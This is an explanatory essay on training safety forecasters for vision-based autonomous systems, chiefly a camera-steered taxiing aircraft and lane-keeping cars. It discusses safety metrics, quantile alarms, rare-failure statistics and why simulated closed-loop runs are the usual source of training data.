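# Simulated Test Runs as Training Data for Safety Forecasters of Autonomous Systems

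## What a safety forecaster predicts and what it must learn from

A safety forecaster is a model that tracks an autonomous system as it runs and predicts, usually a few seconds ahead, whether the system will violate a safety requirement. It is one kind of safety monitor, a component that checks a machine during operation and triggers a corrective action, such as an emergency stop, when a hazard develops. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give a very simple example of a safety monitor, for a mobile robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares that distance with the robot's braking distance.

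Rules like this are hard to write for a machine that navigates with a camera and a neural network, because no simple condition on pixel values separates safe moments from dangerous ones. The network's own confidence score is little help, since networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers therefore train a safety forecaster to recognize warning signs from records of earlier runs, usually simulated ones. The contents these records need depend on what the forecaster computes.

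### An aircraft that steers by camera

A common example in this research is an aircraft that taxies along the centreline of a runway on its own. Boeing developed an experimental system for this task whose learned component, the part whose behaviour comes from training, is a neural network called TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how TaxiNet estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

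Other researchers have worked with smaller versions. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses a network with three hidden layers, which receives one image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, while a simulated Cessna 208B taxies at 5 metres per second. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) puts the same task into three equations:

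φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

θ ← θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ

Here p is the aircraft's true cross-track position, θ is its true heading error, and p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates of the two. The steering angle is φ, the speed is v, the time step is Δt, and L is the distance between the front and rear wheels. The estimates set the steering, the steering changes the heading, and the heading changes the position. The new position then determines the next camera image. The system therefore runs in closed loop, meaning that its outputs change its later inputs. A poor estimate has a lasting effect because it moves the aircraft, which changes all later images.

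A run is one recorded execution from start to end, and its scenario is the set of conditions under which it takes place. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) builds a forecaster for the taxiing task and describes each scenario by four quantities: time of day, cloud cover, starting cross-track error and starting heading error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes taxiing scenarios much more coarsely, using only a lighting condition and a duration, such as 20 time steps in bright light.

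The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The term comes from the car industry. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted it for learned components and gives limits on environment, geography and time of day as examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines such a domain for a network that finds the runway during landing. It requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a specified approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and with at most 10 degrees of roll. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of a public landing dataset against the cone, and only about 64% fell inside it.

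### The safety metric and the forecast

"Stay within 5 metres of the centreline" is a requirement that the aircraft either meets or breaks. A forecaster works better with a quantity that also shows how close the aircraft is to breaking it. Sharifi and colleagues use the safety metric

y = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m.

At 2 metres from the centreline y is −3, at 4.7 metres it is −0.3, and at 5 metres it reaches zero and the violation begins. Any value of zero or more means violation. Some papers, such as *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024), use the opposite sign, so a negative value marks the unsafe state. The formula uses the true distance, not the network's estimate of it. Sharifi and colleagues obtain the true distance by comparing the positions of the aircraft and the centreline.

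Sharifi and colleagues chose the 5-metre limit based on the aircraft's size and taxiing speed, and set a second limit of 5 degrees on the heading error. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was stricter, at 1.5 metres. An aircraft that drifts 3 metres off and comes back violates Boeing's limit but not the 5-metre one. The distance itself is therefore worth storing, and not only a label of "safe" or "unsafe", because the label can change when the requirement does.

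At each time step t the forecaster computes

ŷ(t+1 … t+h) = g( h, y(t−k … t), o(t−k … t), x ).

A safety forecaster takes in recent values of the safety metric, y, recent outputs of the learned component, o, and the scenario, x, and predicts a series of future metric values. The lookback k is how far back the input data go, and the horizon h is how far ahead the forecast extends. In their main taxiing experiments, Sharifi and colleagues set the horizon to 3 seconds, which they take as the minimum time a person needs to react and take over, and the lookback to three times that. A longer horizon leaves more time to respond but tends to make the forecasts worse.

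Under the violation rule, the forecaster raises an alarm if the largest metric value it forecasts over the horizon is zero or more.

The forecasters are probabilistic and give a distribution of the metric's possible values for every future second. Quantiles can be read from this distribution. The q-quantile is the value that the metric will stay below with probability q, according to the forecast, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. Suppose the aircraft is 4.3 metres from the centreline and drifting outward, and the forecaster produces the following (invented) figures.

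| | in 1 s | in 2 s | in 3 s | largest y | alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median distance | 4.5 m | 4.6 m | 4.7 m | −0.3 | no |
| Median y | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | | |
| 0.995-quantile of distance | 4.7 m | 4.9 m | 5.1 m | +0.1 | yes |
| 0.995-quantile of y | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | | |

Both answers come from the same forecast. In the median outcome, the aircraft stays 30 centimetres inside the limit, while at the upper quantile, which represents a bad but possible outcome, it ends up 10 centimetres outside.

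The choice of quantile also determines how much risk can remain when the forecaster gives no warning. If the 0.995-quantile of y stays below zero at each of the three steps, the forecast probability of a violation is at most 0.5% at each step, and so at most 1.5% across all three. If the forecaster used the median instead, it could give no warning even when the forecast probability was nearly 50% at every step. These bounds hold only if the forecast probabilities are right, which depends on the training data.

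### Why safety use favours the upper quantile

The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A missed violation can put an aircraft off the runway. A false alarm, in the taxiing case, makes the system disengage or stop unnecessarily, which delays flights. Two standard measures track these mistakes separately. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the forecaster predicts.

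Take 1,000 moments of operation, 100 of which come shortly before a violation (the counts are again invented). A forecaster that uses the median raises 60 alarms, of which 57 are correct. Its precision is 95% but its recall only 57%, and it misses 43 violations. With the upper quantile it raises 130 alarms, of which 95 are correct. Precision drops to 73%, recall rises to 95%, and the misses fall to five, at the price of 35 false alarms where there had been three. Sharifi and colleagues saw recall go up and precision go down in this way in both of their case studies. To compare forecasters they combine the two measures into one score that gives recall more weight:

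F₃ = 10 · precision · recall / (9 · precision + recall).

The median forecaster in the example scores 0.59 and the upper-quantile one 0.92. The weighting depends on how much each kind of error matters to the operator, and another operator could reasonably choose a different weighting. A monitor that raised an alarm at every time step would have perfect recall, but operators would switch it off.

A forecaster can learn a quantile directly if training penalises errors unevenly. The quantile loss for a true value y and a forecast ŷ is q · (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low and (1 − q) · (ŷ − y) when it is too high. For q = 0.5, errors in both directions are penalised equally, and the forecaster learns to predict the median. For q = 0.995, the loss is 0.0995 for a forecast 0.1 metres too low and 0.0005 for one 0.1 metres too high, a ratio of 199 to 1. Training therefore pushes the forecast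 upward until only about one true value in 200 lies above it.

### Unfamiliar inputs, uncertain outputs and unsafe systems

Most monitors for learned components predict something else, namely whether the component is wrong. They go about it in two main ways.

One approach is to look for unfamiliar inputs. Developers often assume that training, test and operating data come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption, and the monitor looks for inputs that violate it. Dario and colleagues built a simple version for their landing network. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training image, and their monitor rejects any new image with an extreme value on any of the four. More elaborate versions train a second network to compress and reconstruct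 the training images, and treat a badly reconstructed image as unfamiliar.

The other way is to estimate the uncertainty in the component's answer. A popular technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. If the answers vary widely, the monitor discards them. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the fast approximations are not yet reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

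The boundaries between these methods are not settled. Dario and colleagues want to reserve "out-of-distribution" for monitors that examine inputs, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the term to checks on outputs and proposes a further monitor for the network's internal features. The more important problem is that familiarity is only a rough guide to whether a network will be correct. A network may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on some ordinary ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside that set.

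Detecting every error a component makes is not enough to monitor safety, because some errors are harmless. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage ahead of it for a truck but keeps a safe distance, so nobody is in danger. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others on a car's obstacle detector, whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

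The taxiing equations illustrate this numerically. Suppose that the network's position estimate is always off by 2 metres and its heading estimate is correct. The controller steers until the *estimated* position is zero, so the aircraft settles 2 metres to one side of the centreline. Every position estimate is wrong, but the aircraft still meets the 5-metre requirement. The same error permanently violates Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. If the error is instead 6 metres in a single image and zero afterwards, it affects one second of steering before the next image starts to correct it. Whether that second matters depends on the aircraft's position and heading at the time. A monitor that receives only the image, or only the network's estimate from it, lacks this information.

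This is the main argument for forecasting the safety metric. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), another study of taxiing, also defines failure at the level of the aircraft. It counts an excessive deviation from the centreline, in distance or angle, as an error, rather than a wrong estimate. Component-level monitors still have one advantage, which is the data they require. A detector of unfamiliar images needs only the ordinary images from training, whereas a forecaster of violations needs records of what happened to the whole system afterwards. A forecaster is also a learned component and can itself fail in unfamiliar conditions, so it makes sense to run it alongside a component-level monitor.

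### What a training example has to contain

A forecaster can work without data from earlier runs. Henzinger and colleagues fit a polynomial to the last few observed states of a system and extend the curve into the future. This refines the time-to-collision calculation, which assumes that a vehicle continues at its current velocity. They tested the method on a simulated model race car that had to stay at least half a metre from the track boundaries. With controllers that steer toward the widest gap, it caught over 99% of violations half a second ahead and correctly raised no alarm in 94.6% of safe cases. At one second ahead, it still caught over 99% of violations, but correctly raised no alarm in only 73.8% of safe cases. These figures do not carry over to a taxiing aircraft, which is slower and moves more smoothly. For an aircraft as well, though, a curve through past positions contains no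 information about low sun on the runway or an estimate that has begun to drift. Training data can supply this information. How much it adds in the taxiing case is unclear, because Sharifi and colleagues compared four trained forecasters with each other and not with extrapolation.

Each training example is a window from a run, with a length equal to the lookback plus the horizon. The forecasting function determines what the window must contain.

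The training data must include the learned component's outputs at every step of the lookback. The forecaster doesn't need the component's weights or training images, which companies that assemble autonomous systems often can't access because they buy the component from a supplier. The data must also include the scenario, because the same sequence of estimates may be harmless at noon but a warning sign under afternoon cloud.

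The true safety metric must cover the whole window, because the forecaster takes it as an input over the lookback and learns to predict it over the horizon. The forecaster still needs this input in operation, so the system must keep measuring its true distance from the centreline by some means other than the camera network. Sharifi and colleagues assume that GPS can do this, and argue that a proper safety requirement is measurable anyway. That seems fair for a runway, but it is a stronger assumption for a robot indoors. Wherever the independent measurement is poor, the forecaster loses one of its three inputs.

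Finally, enough of the windows have to end in violation. A forecaster of this type learns where the upper quantile lies from the rare cases near it, about one in 200 when q is 0.995, although other methods can learn from normal runs alone. Failures also make up a smaller share of windows than of runs. A run of 200 seconds contains 189 windows of 12 seconds (9 of lookback and 3 of horizon). If the aircraft crosses the 5-metre line for a single second in the middle of the run, only three of those windows have the crossing in their horizon.

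Meeting these demands requires complete closed-loop runs, including many in which the aircraft leaves its safe zone. A collection of runway photographs labelled with the correct positions, however large, would show how often the network is wrong, but not where the aircraft goes when the controller acts on a wrong estimate and the next image comes from the new position.

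## Why simulated test runs are the usual source

Researchers mostly get such runs from simulators. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. A safety forecaster needs many violations, each recorded with the seconds that led up to it.
2. Real operation produces too few violations, and provoking them on purpose is dangerous.
3. A simulator records the true safety metric, and engineers can set the conditions of a run and repeat them.
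4. Developers already test in simulators, so the records exist.
5. Simulated runs resemble real ones closely enough for the forecaster to work outside the simulator.

The fifth premise carries the most doubt. The other four mostly hold, though each needs some qualification.

### The need for violations and their lead-up

Runs that stay well inside the limit are a poor guide to what happens near it. In many of the simulated taxi runs that Sharifi and colleagues recorded, the network treated an imaginary line as the centreline, and the aircraft kept taxiing along it. This line was parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres to one side. A forecaster trained only on runs that stayed within 2 metres of the centreline would have no example of this. It would forecast a return to the centreline, because every deviation in its training data ended that way.

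It is harder to say how many violations are enough, but the 0.995-quantile gives a rough idea of the scale, because only one case in 200 lies above it. Suppose engineers want 20 such cases in each of 50 situations, perhaps combinations of light, cloud and position (both numbers are invented). They then need 50 × 20 × 200 = 200,000 windows. The 1,996 taxi runs contain about 377,000 windows of 12 seconds, but neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 seconds, so they hold much less independent information than 377,000 separate windows would.

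Some monitors can be trained without any violations. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, trained an image-reconstruction monitor on 120,624 images of sunny driving from a car simulator made by the online school Udacity. The best version predicted 93% of misbehaviours for one driving network, 83% for another and 80% for a third. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, also used only normal driving, from which they set the alarm threshold. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles, which measure uncertainty as the spread of answers that several copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, give for the same image. Their best monitor reached an F₃ score of 0.94.

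So the first premise holds for forecasters that predict a safety metric, but not for monitors that look for anything unusual. The good results of these monitors need careful reading, because Hussain and colleagues trained theirs in sunshine and tested it in rain, fog and snow, where unfamiliar images and dangerous situations tended to occur together. Such a monitor has fewer unusual features to detect when an aircraft drifts off the centreline in ordinary weather. Developers also need failures to test a monitor, however they trained it. Grewal and colleagues tested theirs on more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures.

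### How rare violations are in real operation

The taxiing data contain 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each, or about 111 hours in total. In 52% of the runs, the aircraft broke the 5-metre limit during the last fifth of the run, which Sharifi and colleagues set aside for testing. At least 1,038 runs therefore included a violation, and the count would be higher if any other runs broke the limit only earlier.

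Now suppose that a real aircraft breaks the limit in one run out of 10,000. To record 1,038 runs with a violation, its operators would need

1,038 × 10,000 ≈ 10.4 million runs, or 10.4 million × 200 s ≈ 577,000 hours.

A hundred aircraft that each taxied for an hour a day would take almost 16 years. The hour a day is an assumption, and doubling it would halve the time.

| Share of runs with a violation | Runs needed for 1,038 such runs | Hours of taxiing |
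| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 in 100 (the simulated set) | 1,996 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 103,800 | 5,770 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.04 million | 57,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.4 million | 577,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.04 billion | 57.7 million |

This difference comes from the failure rate, not the simulator's speed. A simulated aircraft can leave the centreline on half its trips without harming anyone, but nobody would operate a real aircraft that did. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports that each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes because the simulator runs in real time. Several computers can run trips in parallel, but each trip still takes about as long as a real one. Sharifi and colleagues also spread their scenarios evenly over the possible conditions, including difficult ones, and used a small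 open-source network because they could not get access to Boeing's. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how often a finished product would fail.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who at the time caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States. At exactly that rate, the probability of driving N miles without a death is exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ · N), which falls to 5% at N ≈ 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

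That distance is now within reach. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But a forecaster needs examples of failures, which remain rare, whereas Kalra and Paddock needed miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's rates below count all crashes, regardless of fault. The last column divides 1,038 by each rate.

| Type of crash | Crashes per million miles | Miles needed for 1,038 crashes |
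| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 1.5 billion |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 3.6 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | about 100 billion |

These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Even at the institute's rate for Waymo, which is higher than the company's, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 800 million miles to have 1,038 crashes.

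Many of these crashes would also be of limited use. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Single-vehicle crashes are the closest match to an aircraft drifting off its centreline, and in 271 million miles Waymo counted two with an injury and none with an airbag deployment.

In a 2024 paper on autonomous vehicles, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the underlying statistical problem the "curse of rarity". Few recorded miles contain any information about the events that matter, so the rarer the events, the more data is needed for a given accuracy. If violations occur in a share p of runs, an estimate of p from n runs has a relative error of about 1/√(n·p). Reducing the error to 10% requires n·p to be 100, which means enough runs to collect about 100 violations. A developer who makes the system ten times safer then needs ten times as many runs to estimate the remaining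 failure rate with the same accuracy.

#### Do large fleets now record enough?

This argument was stronger when driverless fleets were small. Federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that rate, Waymo would record 1,038 crashes in under eight months. Infobae also reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 13 million rides in six months, or roughly one crash per 16,000 rides. An assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not absurd, at least for cars in traffic.

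Some of the 797 crashes are very minor. The federal rules count any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile per hour. But a fleet also records near misses, and a forecaster of the safety metric can learn something from these too.

The usual reply, that few developers have a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles and that each new software version starts from zero, is only partly right. Most makers of aircraft and robots do lack such a fleet. A new version can also make old records less useful, because a forecaster learns how a particular component's errors develop into violations, and a retrained component makes different errors. If a company released a new version every two months, 797 crashes in half a year would come to about 266 per version. But a record of another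 driver hitting a stationary self-driving taxi stays useful, because the taxi's software version hardly matters in such a crash. Records of a taxiing aircraft lose more of their value when the software changes, because the aircraft has the runway mostly to itself and causes nearly all its violations through its own steering.

Engineers could also cause real failures on purpose, but they wouldn't do this a thousand times with full-size machines. Sharifi and colleagues point out that accidents during taxiing have killed people and destroyed aircraft. Tests with a safety driver avoid this danger, but the driver takes over before the violation, so the record stops where the data would be most useful for training the forecaster. It shows that the driver was worried, but not whether the system would have recovered.

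### What a simulator records and a log cannot

A simulator calculates the position of every object to draw the scene, so the true distance from the centreline is available at every time step, with no measurement error. A real aircraft has no error-free source for this distance. He and Schumann list the signals that a monitor can use in operation and note that these "cannot contain ground truth values", and they add the aircraft's navigation system to improve on the camera network.

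Training on exact values has a drawback, because in operation the forecaster gets the metric from a sensor, whose readings can contain errors. If GPS places the aircraft 1 metre too far from the centreline, a true y of −0.5 becomes +0.5, which counts as a violation. Training on exact values alone does not prepare the forecaster for such errors, so engineers would do well to add realistic sensor noise to the simulated metric before training.

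A clearer advantage of simulation is that engineers control the conditions. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the starting position and heading of a simulated taxiing aircraft and recorded which runs stayed within a given distance of the centreline. About half stayed within 40 feet (about 12 metres). Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right, which suggested a possible weakness in the training images, the camera position or the controller. Engineers can investigate such a result by repeating the same starts in different light or with another network. On a real runway, the light, wind and starting position all change from run to run, so separating their effects takes a great many runs.

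#### Why a recorded log is not enough

Replaying images recorded on real runs shows a new network's errors, as a set of labelled photographs would, but not where those errors would have taken the aircraft. Engineers call this open-loop replay because the network's outputs no longer affect what it receives next. It would be cheaper, since the same recordings could be fed to every new version of the network.

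A recorded run in which the aircraft stayed exactly on the centreline might be replayed to a new network whose position estimate is always 6 metres too high. The recorded safety metric would still be −5, its safest possible value, throughout the replay. A forecaster trained on data from this replay would learn that a 6-metre error is harmless.

The taxiing equations give the closed-loop result for an aircraft that receives one image per second, moves at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and rear wheels. With distances in metres and angles in degrees, the first wrong estimate turns the front wheel by 0.74 × 6 ≈ 4.4 degrees. After five seconds the aircraft is 2.9 metres from the centreline, and after eleven it has crossed the 5-metre limit. The log contains none of the images it would have received along the way, because the recorded aircraft was never in those positions.

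In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) measured how much worse a model performs in a related task when it is trained only on recordings. Their models predict the path that a car should take over the next six seconds, and the car follows it until the model supplies a new one. They trained one model in open loop, on recorded traffic only. For the other, they added two-second simulations in which the car followed the model's own predictions, drifted off the recorded path, and had to return to it. They then tested both models in six-second closed-loop runs and varied how often the car received a new plan. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision at an intersection in Kronach and on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives.

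| Time between plans | 6 s | 3 s | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kronach, open-loop training | 1.28 | 1.84 | 2.60 | 4.40 | 7.25 | 10.00 |
| Kronach, closed-loop training | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 4.56 |
| nuScenes, open-loop training | 2.98 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| nuScenes, closed-loop training | 2.91 | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 3.10 |

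When the model makes a single plan for the whole six seconds, it never faces the results of its own mistakes, and open-loop and closed-loop training perform about equally well. When it replans more often, each new plan starts from a position that earlier plans created. At the highest replanning rate, the open-loop model collided in 10.0% of the Kronach runs and the closed-loop model in 4.56%. The ratios were similar at two sites in Frankfurt, with 14.04% against 5.81% at one and 16.59% against 7.37% at the other. The gap was much smaller on nuScenes, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how crowded the scene is.

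The other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded paths and could not brake or swerve, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a road. A trajectory predictor controls the car, so its errors affect its later inputs and can build up. A safety forecaster's errors do not build up in this way because it only monitors the car until it raises an alarm. The result therefore applies to forecasters only in part. Recordings of other drivers, or of an older system, lack the situations that a system gets into through its own mistakes. Logs of the same system and software version include those situations, and their only problem is that they contain so few violations.

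### Whether the records already exist

Sharifi and colleagues assume that simulation testing has already produced the training data, and they describe such testing as "a common practice for learning-enabled autonomous systems deployed in safety-critical contexts". Grewal and colleagues say that companies combine simulation with test tracks and road tests. Hussain and colleagues say that manufacturers use data from limited field tests to recreate scenarios in simulation.

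Developers run simulations, but the records they keep may not be suitable for training a forecaster. For a lane-keeping car, Sharifi and colleagues reused simulations that Stocco and others had run to evaluate an earlier monitor, ThirdEye. They could do this because the earlier team had stored the car's true distance from the lane centre over time. For a taxiing aircraft, Sharifi and colleagues had no such records and generated all 1,996 runs themselves.

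The likely obstacle to reusing test runs is the format of their results. The analysis software that He and colleagues use accepts three kinds of result from a test run: a safe or unsafe label, a single number such as the largest distance from the centreline, or a complete time series. A test engineer may need only the label, while a forecaster needs the time series. It makes sense for developers to store the full series from the beginning, because this takes few resources compared with the simulation and avoids having to rerun the tests later.

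If the records are unsuitable, a developer can produce new ones with moderate effort, as the 111 hours of taxiing show. It can do the same for a new software version, which it would want to test anyway. So the argument still holds if the fourth premise is only partly true.

The table lists two forecasters and six other monitors to show how common simulation is in practice. SelfOracle is a reconstruction monitor like DeepGuard, and ThirdEye derives a confidence score from maps of the image regions that most influenced the driving network. X-Plane is a flight simulator that pilots also train with. The last column covers only the experiments in the studies named here.

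| Forecaster or monitor | System | Source of data | Failures used in training? | Tested on real hardware? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric forecaster, Sharifi and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | X-Plane runs | Yes | No |
| Metric forecaster, Sharifi and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity runs | Yes | No |
| Runtime monitor, He and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | X-Plane runs | Yes, to set thresholds | No |
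| Monte Carlo dropout, Grewal and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity, normal driving | No | No |
| Deep ensembles, Grewal and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity, normal driving | No | No |
| SelfOracle, as compared by Grewal and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity, normal driving | No | No |
| ThirdEye, as compared by Grewal and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity, normal driving | No | No |
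| DeepGuard, Hussain and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Udacity, normal driving | No | No |

All eight rows in the table depend on simulation, but the table is weak evidence that the whole field does. It covers only two tasks and two simulators, and Andrea Stocco co-wrote the original studies behind six of the rows. A sample from companies with their own vehicles might look quite different. It is fair to call simulated test runs the usual source in academic research on these two tasks, but for industry that is a plausible guess.

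The column on failures shows that five of the eight monitors were trained on normal driving. A real car could have supplied that data safely, but the developers still chose a simulator, so a shortage of real violations cannot be why they used one for training. They probably chose it for cost and convenience, and because they needed plenty of failures for testing. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, similarly say that simulated data is used across machine learning because it is cheaper and faster to produce and avoids privacy restrictions and hazardous measurements.

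### Whether simulated runs resemble real ones

A forecaster trained on simulated test runs could still fail on a real runway. Liu and David list details that simulators often leave out or simplify, such as friction, air resistance, changes of light, noise and sensor delays. A model trained on such a simulation learns its errors. Adding artificial noise only partly helps, they write, because it rarely has the full complexity of real operating conditions.

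To train a forecaster, a simulation only has to match reality in two ways. The learned component has to make similar errors on simulated and real images, and the vehicle has to respond to those errors similarly. For an aircraft taxiing slowly in a straight line, the response is much easier to reproduce than the errors, because a few equations describe the motion quite well. The network that He and colleagues monitored had learned from X-Plane images and then ran in X-Plane. On a real runway, it would face rubber marks, puddles and glare that its training images may never have contained, and it might fail in ways that no simulated run includes.

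Simulation can also produce failures that real operation does not. The imaginary parallel line that misled the network in so many taxi runs may also mislead it on real runways, or it may be a quirk of the simulator's runway surface or of a very small network. If it is a quirk, the forecaster has learned from hundreds of examples to predict a failure that will not occur in operation.

Simulated traffic has its own inaccuracies. Yadav and Meisen also trained models among simulated vehicles that reacted to the car. At the fastest replanning speed on nuScenes, these models collided slightly more often (3.35%) than models trained among vehicles that followed their recorded paths (3.08%), although the difference is within the variation between training runs. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated drivers drift or become passive over several seconds. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds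 of traffic gave the best results at most replanning speeds.

This premise is hard to settle because testing it requires the data that are missing. A developer can easily compare simulated and real runs in normal operation, but the comparison most relevant to a forecaster is of the seconds before a violation. Real examples of those seconds are scarce, which is why the developer turned to a simulator. A simulation could match the real aircraft perfectly within 2 metres of the centreline and be badly wrong at 4.5 metres. Developers can partly avoid this problem by using small, cheap hardware such as model cars, which cost almost nothing to crash, but they would still need to check the full-size vehicle.

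## How test runs become a training set: aircraft taxiing and lane keeping

Sharifi and colleagues trained their forecasters on two collections of simulated runs in a study published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in January 2025. They generated the taxiing runs for this purpose, but reused the lane-keeping runs from the evaluation of ThirdEye, an earlier monitor that Stocco had also worked on. How they prepared the data affects how much the accuracy figures mean.

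### Choosing 1,996 taxi runs

The taxiing runs used X-Plane 11 and TinyTaxiNet, the small open-source substitute for Boeing's network. Each scenario specifies the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.

Each run takes more than three minutes, so it matters which combinations of these values the engineers pick. A regular grid makes poor use of a limited number of runs. With six values for each of the four parameters it needs 6⁴ = 1,296 runs, and with seven it needs 2,401, so about 2,000 runs would cover only six values of each parameter. Random draws give more variety but leave gaps. If engineers divide a parameter's range into 1,996 equal slices and draw 1,996 values at random, the probability that a given slice stays empty is (1 − 1/1,996)^1,996, or about 37%.

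Sharifi and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which avoids these gaps. To draw n scenarios, the method divides each parameter's range into n equal slices and takes one random value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's values and combines them into n scenarios. The table shows an invented example with four runs and two parameters, starting position (−8 to 8 metres) and starting heading (−10 to 10 degrees).

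| Run | Starting position | Its slice | Starting heading | Its slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5.1 m | −8 to −4 | 2.7° | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | −1.2 m | −4 to 0 | −8.4° | −10 to −5 |
| 3 | 3.3 m | 0 to 4 | 6.0° | 5 to 10 |
| 4 | 6.8 m | 4 to 8 | −0.9° | −5 to 0 |

The range of each of the two parameters is divided into 1,996 slices, one for each run, and each slice is used exactly once. The runs therefore have 1,996 different starting positions, instead of the six that a grid would allow.

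The method guarantees an even spread for each parameter separately, but not for combinations. If engineers divide each of the four ranges into seven parts, there are 2,401 combinations, so 1,996 runs leave at least 405 of them without a run. An even spread also doesn't reflect how often an airport has each kind of weather, and the method doesn't cover conditions outside the four parameters.

Each run continued until the aircraft reached its destination on the runway. Once a second, the researchers recorded the network's two estimates and two safety metrics, one for the 5-metre limit on distance and one for the 5-degree limit on heading. The 111 hours of simulated taxiing produced about 1.6 million numbers.

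### From runs to windows

The recorded series have different units and sizes, so Sharifi and colleagues normalised them. They used the z-score, which subtracts the mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

This keeps a series with large numbers from dominating the training. It also moves the violation threshold. If the distance metric has a mean of −2 metres and a standard deviation of 2.5 metres (both invented), the threshold y = 0 becomes z = 0.8. Engineers therefore have to convert a forecast back into metres before they check it for a violation. Otherwise, the monitor would raise an alarm at z = 0, when the aircraft was only 3 metres from the centreline. They should also calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone, since figures for the whole run would include information about the test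 portion.

The next step is to divide each run into 189 windows of 12 seconds. The 1,996 runs yield 377,244 windows, but these are far from independent.

An aircraft that follows the wrong line down the runway for a minute produces dozens of nearly identical windows, all with the same cause. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this reduces the information. For N runs with m windows each, the effective number of independent examples is

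N · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two windows from the same run. If ρ is 0.1, the taxiing data are worth about 19,000 independent windows. At 0.5 they are worth about 4,000, and at 1 only 1,996, the number of runs. The true correlation is unknown and depends on what the engineers want to estimate, but it is surely high for an aircraft that stays on a wrong line. To learn about new situations, a developer gains more from a new run than from cutting more windows out of an old one.

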